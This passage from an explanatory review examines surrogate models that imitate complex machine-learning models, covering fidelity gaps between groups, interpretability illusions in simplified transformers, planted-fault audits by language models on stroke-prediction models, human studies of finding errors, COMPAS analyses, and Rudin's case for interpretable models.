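| Income over $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps were large on the bar-exam data and mostly small elsewhere. The worst of five groups will usually look worse than the worst of two, partly by chance, so the bar-exam data may be less unusual than they appear. When the target was a logistic regression, which is much easier to imitate, no gap exceeded 3.7 points.

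The group with the lowest fidelity can be the majority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but the worse group was only 6.9 points below the average. With two groups, the worse group's distance below the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better group's share of the data. That share is 6.9/20.6, or about a third, so the worse group must have made up about two-thirds of the data.

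The gap between the sexes also depends on the measure. For a tree imitating the logistic regression on the intensive-care data, the share of agreement differed by only 1.2 points between the sexes, but a measure of ranking differed by 8.1 points. The ranking measure is how often the surrogate gives a higher score to a case the target labels positive than to one it labels negative. A high share of agreement is easy to reach in these data because few patients die.

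A surrogate can also misrepresent how fair its target is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate shows the right difference in approval rates between two groups if its wrong approvals minus its wrong rejections, as a share of the group, is the same for both. In the earlier example of a group of 800 with 400 disagreements, if the surrogate wrongly approves 200 people and wrongly rejects 200, the group's approval rate is unchanged even though fidelity is only 50%. If all 400 are wrong rejections, the approval rate is 50 points too low, and a fair target could look severely biased. A reviewer checking for bias therefore needs to know the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

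Attempts to close the gaps had mixed success. Giving extra weight to cases that a first surrogate got wrong reduced LIME's gaps on three of the four data sets. Balancing the number of training examples from each group did little for the trees and in one case substantially widened the gap. Using fewer inputs, which makes a surrogate easier to read, widened the gaps for local surrogates and sometimes for trees.

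### Familiar inputs and new ones

A surrogate may also follow its target closely until the inputs change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied this problem in transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). They simplified one part of a trained network and left the rest alone, as researchers often do to work out how a network operates, rather than fitting a separate surrogate. The simplified copies are much harder to read than a short decision tree, but they raise the same question of whether a match on familiar inputs will hold on new ones.

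The first networks learned to complete strings of nested brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, a network must find the most recent bracket still open. Friedman and colleagues trained the networks on 200,000 strings and tested them on closing brackets at least ten positions after the brackets they closed. The networks were perfect on familiar patterns of opening and closing, even with different bracket types. They were almost perfect on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

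The simplifications all applied to *attention*, the part of a transformer that sets how much each earlier symbol influences the next prediction. Attention compares lists of numbers that represent the symbols. One simplification kept only the few directions in which these lists varied most. Another replaced each list with the nearest of a small set of typical lists. Both used a sample of 1,000 training strings. A third needed no data and gave all the attention to the symbol that scored highest in this comparison.

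A copy that kept only four directions matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the simplified copies differed considerably from the original, which was still almost perfect. A reviewer who relied on the copies would have expected the original to fail where it succeeded. The copies seemed to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but to lose finer details that the original needed for less familiar strings.

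The third simplification erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on both familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. The original often gave the right bracket the most attention but still made a mistake because it also gave some to other brackets. The simplified copy couldn't make that mistake, so a reviewer would have expected the original to handle deep nesting better than it did. This kind of error is more worrying for safety because it hides failures. The result also shows that a simplification can match the original on one kind of new input but not on another.

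Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java code, and simplified one attention component at a time. The simplified copies agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, which were not in the training data. Deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next. Agreement fell most on names that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one component that seemed to copy such names reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the new languages.

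These figures count only characters that the original predicted correctly, so they don't show whether the copies reproduced its mistakes. The networks were also small, and Friedman and colleagues expect that simplifying several components at once might cause larger departures. The experiments don't show how often an ordinary surrogate will fail on new inputs, but they are strong evidence that high fidelity on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee high fidelity on new ones.

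### Why simplification can remove what matters

A later paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), suggests why this happens. The researchers trained networks to compute two facts about the same 32 on/off inputs: an easy one, whether one particular input was on, and a hard one, whether an odd number of four others were on. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy fact accounted for much more of the variation in their internal activations.

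Methods that simplify a network by keeping only its largest sources of variation keep an easy fact before a hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept the two largest, the simplified network still reported the easy fact perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. Beating chance on the hard fact required keeping at least four. Facts that were true in only 10% of the training examples also accounted for less of the variation than equally difficult facts that were true in half of them.

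This could explain the bracket results if familiar strings require only the prominent, easy information and new ones require something subtler. Lampinen and colleagues present this as a possibility because their experiments used different tasks. The pattern also has exceptions. In some image-recognition networks, shape accounted for more of the variation than colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

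Friedman and colleagues think that including unusual inputs when making the simplification might help in some cases. But a method that drops whatever varies least may still drop a rare or difficult feature, even if that feature was present in the data.

### Local surrogates and deeper networks

Local surrogates have an easier task than global ones, but they can also fail when the target model is complicated. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) added hidden layers to a neural network and measured how well LIME's surrogates followed it. With three or more hidden layers, the R² of the usual linear surrogate was often below 0.2. Ordinary decision trees did somewhat better, but their fidelity also levelled off or fell.

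Bouyahia and Kalogeratos propose a *neural decision tree*, which replaces each yes/no question with a gradual transition. Its fidelity held up better as the target grew. They say it remains interpretable because a reader can trace a path through it. However, each prediction blends the answers of several leaves, and they did not test the tree on readers.

The table shows their results on four data sets for a target with four hidden layers. Stability measures how similar LIME's explanations are across repeated runs on the same case. A score of 1 means that the inputs always have the same relative weights.

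| Data set | R², linear | R², tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

Linear surrogates followed this deep network well on two of the data sets, so the number of layers evidently isn't the only thing that affects fidelity. On those two, they also had much higher fidelity than the ordinary tree, but the tree was far better on the California data. Someone choosing a surrogate should therefore try more than one readable form before concluding that the target is too complex.

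The California results also show that a stable explanation can be a poor one. The linear surrogate gave almost identical explanations every time but captured less than a third of the variation in the target's predictions. A user who reran LIME to check its answer would have gained false confidence. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some instability can be useful, because it raises the chance of finding a more faithful explanation. That could help a user who generates many explanations and compares their fidelity, but not one who sees a single explanation.

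Local fidelity also depends on how wide a neighbourhood counts as local. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) varied the width of the neighbourhood around each case and measured the typical gap between the surrogate's probability and the target's (the root mean squared error). When LIME approximated a simple probabilistic classifier on a wine data set, the error rose from 0.009 in the narrowest neighbourhood to 0.848 in the widest. At LIME's default width the error was 0.652, which is worse than always answering 50%, because that guess can never be off by more than 0.5.

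The low error in the narrowest neighbourhood is weak evidence that the surrogate follows its target closely. If a target's output varies only between 0.50 and 0.52, a surrogate that always outputs 0.51 has an error of at most 0.01 but explains none of the variation. R² would show this, because a constant surrogate can't score above 0.

Much of LIME's error at the default width came from fitting the surrogate to inputs drawn from across the whole range of the data. LEMON also fits a linear surrogate but draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood, which reduced the error from 0.652 to 0.303. Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the straight line with one that can bend at several points, and the error fell further, to 0.245. In this example, better sampling reduced the error far more than a more complicated surrogate did, and it didn't make the explanation harder to read.

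Because fidelity can vary so much from case to case, *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting a local surrogate's *coverage*, the share of test cases on which it fits acceptably. An average R² of 0.6 could mean a mediocre fit everywhere, or an excellent fit in most cases and a useless one in the rest.

### Equally faithful surrogates can disagree

Suppose a target rejects loan applicants who have at least two of three risk factors: low income, rented housing and a short time in their job. If all eight combinations are equally common, a surrogate that uses only one of these factors agrees with the target on six of the eight, or 75% of applicants, whichever factor it uses. The three possible surrogates are the same size and have the same fidelity, but each suggests that a different factor decides who gets a loan.

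A surrogate can have perfect fidelity on the test data and still rely on the wrong input when inputs are correlated. Suppose the target rejects people only for low income, and in the test data every low-income applicant rents while everyone else owns a home. A surrogate that uses only housing status then has 100% fidelity, as does one that uses only income. The housing surrogate would lead a reviewer to wrongly accuse the lender of discriminating against renters.

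This ambiguity may help explain why the trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted from one forest changed from run to run. Small differences in the sample can determine which of several nearly equal questions the program picks. A deterministic program would show the reviewer the same choice every time, but that choice would still be arbitrary. DLIME, a LIME variant that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested, had a perfect stability of 1 on all eight data sets, yet its R² on the California data was only 0.26.

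A reviewer who can query the target can do better by building several surrogates and looking for inputs on which they disagree. In the housing example, the target would approve a high-income renter, so that single query would let the reviewer discard the surrogate that uses housing status. The lender's records may contain no such applicant, so here an artificial input is more informative than a realistic one. When the surrogates disagree and none of them consistently matches the target's answers, as with the three risk factors, the reviewer has good reason to think that each surrogate is too small.

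## Does a surrogate help to find faults in the original model?

A reviewer who spots something odd in a surrogate needs to know whether the target model has a real fault. This is hard to study with ordinary models, because nobody has a complete list of their faults. Researchers therefore use *planted-fault tests*, in which they put an error into a model and see whether an auditor who doesn't know about the error reports it.

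The test also needs sound models, because otherwise an auditor that called every model faulty would get a perfect score. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 read the internal numbers of small networks that screened radiotherapy requests. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty networks, but it cleared only two of five sound ones without being pressed for a final answer.

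### A blinded test on stroke models

Liu and Yang used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained four kinds of model: logistic regressions, neural networks, gradient-boosted trees (which add up many small trees) and explainable boosting machines (which add up a curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs). They trained one model of each kind to predict death at six months and another to predict "death or dependency" at six months, which made eight clean models. They then made three faulty copies of each, so the auditor had to examine 32 models, 24 of them with one planted fault.

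There were three kinds of fault:

- **An under-predicted subgroup.** The model's log-odds were 1.0 too low for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women who had lost half of their visual field. A risk of 50% became 27%.
- **A reversed risk factor.** If f(x) is the clean model's output for a patient and f(x₀) is its output for the same patient without the risk factor, the faulty model gave f(x) − 2(f(x) − f(x₀)). A factor that had added 0.8 to the log-odds now subtracted 0.8.
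- **An implausible step.** The log-odds jumped by 1.0, up or down, at an arbitrary point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write code that sent made-up patients to the target and received log-odds, but it had no access to the target's internals. It audited each model three times in separate sessions, and a typical session took 16 minutes. Each time it returned a surrogate and a list of problems, which a program checked using rules that Liu and Yang had fixed beforehand. The instructions didn't mention planted faults, but they listed the three kinds of problem to report.

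Astra's surrogates followed their targets closely, with a mean R² of 0.976 and a median of 128 terms. A conventional 42-term surrogate, of the kind an analyst might fit, reached 0.959. Astra's surrogates were least faithful to the neural networks, with a mean R² of 0.941.

Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 sessions. The program counted a subgroup as found if the overlap between the reported group and the planted one was at least 0.5. The overlap is the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in at least one of them. If the planted group had 100 patients, the reported group had 120, and 80 belonged to both, the overlap would be 80/140 = 0.57.

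The three sessions on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. Astra missed one fault, a reversed risk factor whose original effect was only 0.29 log-odds. The other reversed factors had effects of at least 0.44. Astra may therefore be worse at finding subtle faults, but one miss isn't enough to establish how small an effect it can detect.

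Liu and Yang wrote a script that found all 24 faults, also by queries alone. The script had an advantage because they knew the three kinds of fault and gave it a list of established risk factors. Its success still shows that a reviewer who knows what kinds of fault to look for may not need a language model.

### Why most of the reported problems failed the check

Astra reported many other problems. The program could check 1,089 of its reports, and 655 of them (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail. After seeing the results, they sorted the failures into three classes.

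| Kind of report | Checkable | Passed | Real but small | True for some patients | Not found in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failures were real steps that were smaller than the check's minimum, an average jump of 0.25 log-odds. Their median size was 0.15, and one in eight was below 0.05. The predictions of tree-based models move in steps of all sizes. For example, a boosted model might raise a patient's log-odds by 0.15 at age 72 because some of its trees split there, which would move a risk of 50% to about 54%. A report of such a step is true, but few hospitals would change a model because of it.

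Of the checkable reports, 15% described something that the program could not find in the model at all. Reports of steps, which are easy to verify, lower this figure. Among reports about subgroups and wrong directions, 80 of 168 (48%) described something the program could not find. A hospital would most want to act on these reports, since they concern whole groups of patients or well-known risk factors.

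The order of the list helped only when the model had a planted fault. In 68 of the 69 successful sessions, Astra put that fault first. But it listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models, and in 11 of those the first problem listed did not exist in the model. A reviewer doesn't know in advance whether a model is clean, so she would have to check the first item. She can do this by querying the target, without data on patients' outcomes.

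An unexpected relationship that a model has learned may not hold in patients. Astra found 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

### Did the surrogates expose the faults?

Liu and Yang's study doesn't show whether a surrogate helps to find faults in the original model. No human reviewer took part. Astra queried the target models directly, so it may have found the faults through its own experiments and written the surrogates separately. Liu and Yang didn't test whether a reader could have found the faults from the surrogates alone.

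The high R² doesn't settle the matter, because a surrogate can score well and leave the fault out. The analyst's surrogate included only two pairs of inputs, and neither pair matched any of the eight planted subgroups. Its R² was still at least 0.90 on every model. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the target's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 across patients, and a fault lowers them by 1.0 for 7% of patients. A surrogate that captured everything except the fault could have an R² of

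1 − (0.07 × 0.93) / 1.5² = 0.97

A rarer fault would leave even less trace. One fault that Nusrat and Nusrat planted affected only requests that named a missing structure and had a treatment volume between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. About one in 400 of the requests they drew evenly from the whole range met both conditions. Claude read the networks directly and found this fault in only one of three.

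An earlier study by Liu and Yang (2026), *Computation, not weight access*, comes closer to testing the surrogates themselves. They trained networks on simulated patients and planted a relationship in the data, such as a risk that rose only once a laboratory value passed 6. A program then looked for this relationship in the surrogates that Astra wrote. When Astra could run code, its surrogate contained at least half of the planted effect in all 39 sessions, and it showed no such effect in 21 sessions on networks trained without it. These surrogates therefore contained the information a reader would need, but the program was set up to check for the planted relationship, and a human reader wouldn't know where to look.

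### When people do the looking

In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), Tan, Hooker and colleagues gave 50 people with some training in machine learning a surrogate of a neural network that predicted bicycle rentals. The data contained an error that made demand look lower in spring than in winter, and the network had learned it. In their last question, the researchers told participants that the data contained one error and asked where it might be.

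A third of those who read an additive surrogate, with one curve for each of five inputs, found the error. Of those who read a decision tree, 8% found it, and nobody who read a set of five rules did. The tree was four questions deep, the largest that would fit legibly on a printed page. Only 24 people read the tree or the curves, so the difference between them is about three people and could be due to chance. The low success rates are more informative, because these readers knew there was an error to find.

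Professionals did little better when nobody warned them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model of people's incomes. Some read a directly learned additive model, and others read SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model. The data had four defects. In one, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Four people questioned the spike, and another noticed it but decided it "makes sense". On average, each person noticed one defect, even though any expression of doubt counted as noticing. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

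Surrogates have also helped people find faults. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes an image classifier deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Before seeing local explanations, 10 of 27 people trusted it. Afterwards only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no good classifier for comparison, so it doesn't show whether explanations would also have made people distrust one.

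*Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) used a surrogate to check a credit-risk network against 16 rules about which way its inputs should push the score. The surrogate followed 15 of them. The exception was the number of months since a customer's latest account opened, which pushed the score up when it should have pushed it down. When the researchers varied that input in the network itself, the score rose for 70% of customers. As a reviewer would hope, the surrogate pointed to a specific fault that a few queries confirmed. The researchers also knew which direction to expect, whereas Kaur and colleagues' participants had to work out for themselves what looked wrong.

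Even when a surrogate reveals a fault, it may attribute it to the wrong input. In another experiment with the bicycle data, Tan, Hooker and colleagues doubled the recorded rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18. The surrogate correctly showed a bump in the curve for temperature, but it also showed one in the curve for how warm the day felt, because the two inputs were almost perfectly correlated and the surrogate had divided the effect between them.

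### Comparing the surrogate with real outcomes

A surrogate on its own shows what the target does, and the reviewer has to judge whether that is right. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) proposed using recorded outcomes to help with that judgment. It fits two additive models to the same records. One is a surrogate that imitates the target's scores, and the other is an outcome model that predicts what actually happened. Each input has its own curve in both models, so a reviewer can subtract one curve from the other. If being 19 adds 0.8 to a defendant's risk in the surrogate but 0.3 in the outcome model, the target may overstate the risk at that age by 0.5.

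The method needs only a table of past cases with their scores and outcomes, so it works even when the reviewer can't query the target. It doesn't suit decision trees, because two trees may have entirely different splits, with no matching parts to subtract. Both models must also use the same scale, so Tan and colleagues had to adjust two of their four sets of scores first.

Two of the data sets had known answers. The first was a formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in clothing. The surrogate recovered all three weights and gave the other inputs no weight. The second data set was a Chicago police score. There, the surrogate relied on the eight inputs the police said they used and ignored eight others, including race and sex.

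The other two models were commercial. The third scored loans from Lending Club, an online lender. Having a mortgage in 2007 and 2008 raised the real risk of default more than it raised the lender's score. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender may have been slow to update its model during the housing crisis. The fourth was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The number of previous offences had a similar effect in the surrogate and the outcome model. But COMPAS appeared to overstate the risk for Black defendants and women, and to understate it for white defendants, men, and people aged 18 or 19.

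Tan and colleagues acknowledge several possible explanations for these differences. Few of the defendants were very young or very old, and the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination. The most serious problem is that COMPAS uses information that the records lack. Tan and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the surrogate and the outcome model tended to make large errors on the same people, which would suggest that both models lack an input that matters to the score and to the outcome. They found this pattern for COMPAS but saw little or no sign of it in the other three data sets. No surrogate of COMPAS did well, and even a random forest was typically off by two points on a ten-point scale.

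*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) went further and called this kind of analysis of COMPAS invalid. COMPAS draws on 137 questionnaire items, and the public records contained none of those about work, education or drug use. Suppose a score adds one point for unemployment and ignores age, and 60% of young defendants are unemployed but only 20% of older ones. A surrogate without employment data will add 0.4 points for being young. Its predictions may be quite good, but a reviewer reading it will wrongly conclude that the score penalises youth.

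Rudin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by looking only at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. That minimum fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33 but by only 0.021 a year after 50, although the maker's documentation describes a straight line. They also found that programs could predict COMPAS scores equally well with or without race. Their work casts doubt on the apparent racial bias in the surrogate but doesn't rule bias out. They acknowledge that it rests on assumptions only the maker of COMPAS could verify.

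### Disagreement as a guide to where to look

The cases that a surrogate gets wrong can also help to find faults. The script that found every fault in the stroke models looked for subgroups by fitting a simple additive formula to the target's outputs and searching for groups of patients whose predictions departed from it. The planted subgroups stood out because the formula was too simple to reproduce them.

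Liu and Yang used the same idea on a network trained on simulated records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65. A script that searched the disagreements between the network and an additive surrogate did as well as four of the five language models they tested. A reversed risk factor will usually be visible in the surrogate itself, while a fault confined to an unusual combination of inputs is more likely to appear as a disagreement between the surrogate and the original model.

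When the small model and the target disagree, the target may be right and the small model too crude, so finding faults can involve a lot of sorting. *Evaluation of Embedded AI Through Model Difference Analysis* (Deé-Lukács, Földvári and Pataricza, 2025) compares a neural network that detects faults in a metro train's air compressor with a decision tree. The paper calls the tree a surrogate, but the tree learned directly from the true labels. The two models disagreed on 3,874 of 303,390 readings. The network was wrong on 137 of those, or 3.5%, compared with 0.5% of all readings.

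| Network's error | Total | Tree disagreed | Tree made the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a fault | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Raised a false alarm | 1,326 | 47 | 1,279 |

The disagreements included every fault that the network missed but hardly any of its false alarms, because the researchers had trained the tree to catch almost every fault, even though this made it raise many false alarms of its own. That may be a good trade-off for a safety engineer. A true surrogate would probably have been less useful, because it would have learned to miss some of the same 90 faults as the network, and those would not have appeared as disagreements.

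Surrogates can also help to choose which cases to send to the target. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method for measuring whether a model ranks cases less accurately for one social group than for another. The surrogate agreed with the target more often as the number of queries grew, but its estimate of the gap between groups became reliable only after about 500 to 750 queries. The method therefore uses the surrogate only to help select the next queries, and calculates the gap from the target's answers.

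## Why not use the small model instead of the complex one?

A reviewer who finds a fault in a surrogate still has to look for it in the target model, so she has two models to examine. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should usually use a single model that people can read, instead of a complex model with a separate explanation.

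### An explanation that matched perfectly

Rudin argues that if a surrogate matched its target's output on every input, nobody would need the target, because people could use the surrogate instead and also read it. If it matched on only 90% of inputs, it would be wrong about the target on the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that people could then trust neither model.

The first half of the argument holds only if the perfect surrogate is small enough to read. The single decision tree that exactly reproduces a small forest trained on breast cancer data has 890 leaves and is no easier to read than the forest.

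A reviewer who can query both models can check whether they agree on a particular case, so she knows when to ignore the surrogate. But she can't tell from this whether they agree for the same reason. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this problem when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a score used in the US to predict reoffending, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the linear model could have used race in their place.

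A poor explanation is also not evidence that the target model is bad, since a long record of accurate predictions could justify relying on the model. But that record would not help a prisoner who wants to dispute the reasons for a parole decision.

### Three rules in place of COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example of a replacement is a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

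```
If age is 18-20 and sex is male:                    arrest
Otherwise, if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences:  arrest
Otherwise, if more than 3 prior offences:           arrest
Otherwise:                                          no arrest
```

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The CORELS program found the list by trading off error against size in the same way as the formula for fitting surrogates, but it measured error against real outcomes instead of a target's answers. If the size penalty λ is 0.01, a rule must correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth including.

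Using fewer inputs also reduces the chance of a clerical error. If 1% of entries are wrong and the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries has at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With three entries, the probability is 3%.

The list may not be fair, since it predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested, but a defence lawyer can see this rule and challenge it. COMPAS doesn't take into account the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

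However, COMPAS is weak evidence about complexity. Rudin notes that its documentation describes a model people could read if the company published it, so the obstacle is secrecy. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well, and one won a prize.

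A readable model can also help its makers improve their data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again. Their most accurate models used few inputs.

Rudin suggests that for some high-stakes decisions, regulators could ban black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Even this would produce the kind of comparison Menzies found missing from most papers on language models in software engineering.

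### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

Rudin's proposals matter most if accurate, readable models are common. She expects them to be common because of the *Rashomon effect*, which means that many different models fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this precise. Let F be the collection of models under consideration, L(f) the error of model f on the training data, and f* the model with the lowest error. The *Rashomon set* contains every model f in F for which

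L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where θ is the extra error that someone is willing to accept. If the best model is wrong on 10% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong on no more than 11%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all the models in F that belong to the set.

A large set is more likely to contain at least one simple model. Suppose F includes 10,000 small trees, each as likely to be in the set as any other model. If the ratio is one in 1,000, the set almost certainly contains at least one small tree. If the ratio is one in a million, the chance is about 1%.

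However, small trees are not a random sample of models. For example, no small tree does better than chance when the outcome is the parity of ten inputs. Semenova and colleagues therefore rely on assumptions about how well simple models can approximate complex ones to prove that simple, accurate models exist.

They also suggest running several standard learning programs on the data as a check. If the programs perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. The check is useful because finding the best small model can take far more computation than running the standard programs.

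Many different models can often fit the same data about equally well, which is called the Rashomon effect. This makes it easier to replace a complex model with a small one, but harder to learn about the complex model from a small one fitted separately to the same data.

### How noise helps simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that Rashomon sets are often large because many outcomes are partly random. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again may depend on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows when the prediction is made.

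A short calculation shows one way that noise helps. If a model's error is e and each label then flips with probability ρ, its measured error becomes

e + ρ(1 − 2e)

Suppose a complex model is wrong on 10% of cases and a simple one on 14%. If 20% of the labels flip, their measured errors become 26% and 28.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so if θ is 3 points, the simple model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

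Whether the simple model is almost as good depends on the source of the noise. If the flips are chance events that nobody could have predicted, the true gap is 2.4 points. If they are recording errors, the complex model still makes 4 fewer real mistakes per 100 cases, and the faulty records make its advantage look smaller than it is.

Semenova and colleagues emphasise a less direct effect of noise. Noise makes a model's training score a less reliable guide to how it will do on new cases. Analysts notice this when they test their models on held-out data, so they switch to simpler kinds of model. Among simpler models, a larger share perform almost as well as the best one.

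Their experiments support these steps. When they added noise to four data sets, the best tree depth in testing decreased. On 19 data sets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they allowed more complex trees or linear models. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the Rashomon set rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds. The argument is weakest where labels are reliable and the pattern is complicated, as in many image-recognition tasks.

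### Does following a branch produce the effect it shows?

Menzies and colleagues make a similar case for EZR, because when a tree makes the decisions, anyone who reads it sees the real decision rule. But they go further and treat the improvement shown in a branch as what a manager would gain by following it.

Rayegan and Menzies do the same when they compare EZR with other explanation methods. They use Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which distinguishes seeing that two things occur together, changing one of them, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. They say EZR trees support all three kinds of reasoning, because a user can change an input and follow the tree to a new leaf.

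Following the tree to a new leaf shows what the *tree* would predict, not what would happen if someone changed the real project. In the earlier example, skilled analysts tend to work on well-funded projects. Suppose 80% of well-funded projects succeed and 40% of the others do, whatever the skill of their analysts.

| | Projects | Well funded | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled analysts | 100 | 80 | 72 |
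| Less skilled analysts | 100 | 20 | 48 |

A tree that splits on skill shows success rates of 72% and 48%, so better analysts appear to add 24 percentage points. To find the effect of *assigning* skilled analysts, one has to average over funding as it is distributed among all 200 projects:

P(success | do(skilled)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

The "do" means that somebody sets the value instead of observing it. The result for less skilled analysts is also 0.6, so hiring more skilled ones would not change it. A tree with data on funding could show this, but company records may not include funding, and a tree grown from a few dozen labels may leave it out.

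In their 2026 paper on causality, Rayegan and Menzies place ordinary decision trees only on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, because such trees can't tell whether an input affects the outcome, the outcome affects the input, or something else affects both. This contradicts their earlier claim about EZR. Their proposed "causal" trees don't fully solve the problem, since the rule for choosing questions is mathematically equivalent to a standard measure of association. The new element is the filter that removes suspicious inputs.

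The causal reading is more plausible for software configuration, where testers choose the settings and measure the results. But EZR mostly labels configurations that resemble good ones, so two settings that were unrelated in the full table may be correlated in the labelled rows. The tree could then show one setting's effect as the other's. Engineers can usually check by changing that setting and running the program again, but a manager has no similarly quick way to test a hiring decision.

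Programs that try to infer causes from existing data are not yet a reliable substitute. Rayegan and Menzies cite a study in which small changes to the software data or the method typically altered more than half of the causal links that such programs inferred.

### Surrogates as toy models

The philosopher Páez agrees with Rudin that a surrogate with all the missing detail restored would be the complex model itself, but he still thinks simple surrogates are worth having. He compares them to toy models in science. The ideal gas model treats molecules as infinitely small and assumes they never collide. Both assumptions are false, yet a student who uses the model can correctly predict that halving a gas's volume at constant temperature will roughly double its pressure.

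Páez treats understanding a model as the ability to use it successfully and to say correctly what it would do if an input were different. He holds that a surrogate must approximate the target's performance reasonably well, and that user studies must show that people can interpret the surrogate.

This defence is reasonable, but only if "performance" means fidelity rather than accuracy. "What if" questions also tend to involve unusual inputs, and fidelity on familiar inputs is a poor guide to fidelity on unusual ones. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas model fails, for example at very high pressure. A reviewer has no comparable theory for a surrogate, so she has to test it on the inputs she wants to ask about.

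Two of Páez's three main examples support Rudin's position, because they are small models learned directly from data. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only age and previous failures to appear in court, yet it performed as well as random forests with 64 inputs. A court with that checklist would have little reason to use a random forest. The third example, a tree extracted from a forest that predicts diabetes risk, is the only surrogate of the three.

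The best reason to keep surrogates is that many reviewers can't choose which model an organisation uses. Rudin's advice is for people who build, buy or regulate models, but an outside auditor may have to examine a lender's existing model whether or not a better one exists. Rudin sees policy as the only way to overcome companies' incentive to keep profitable models secret. Vidal and Ferry say that explanations generated afterwards are particularly important when a model that is transparent by design isn't feasible.

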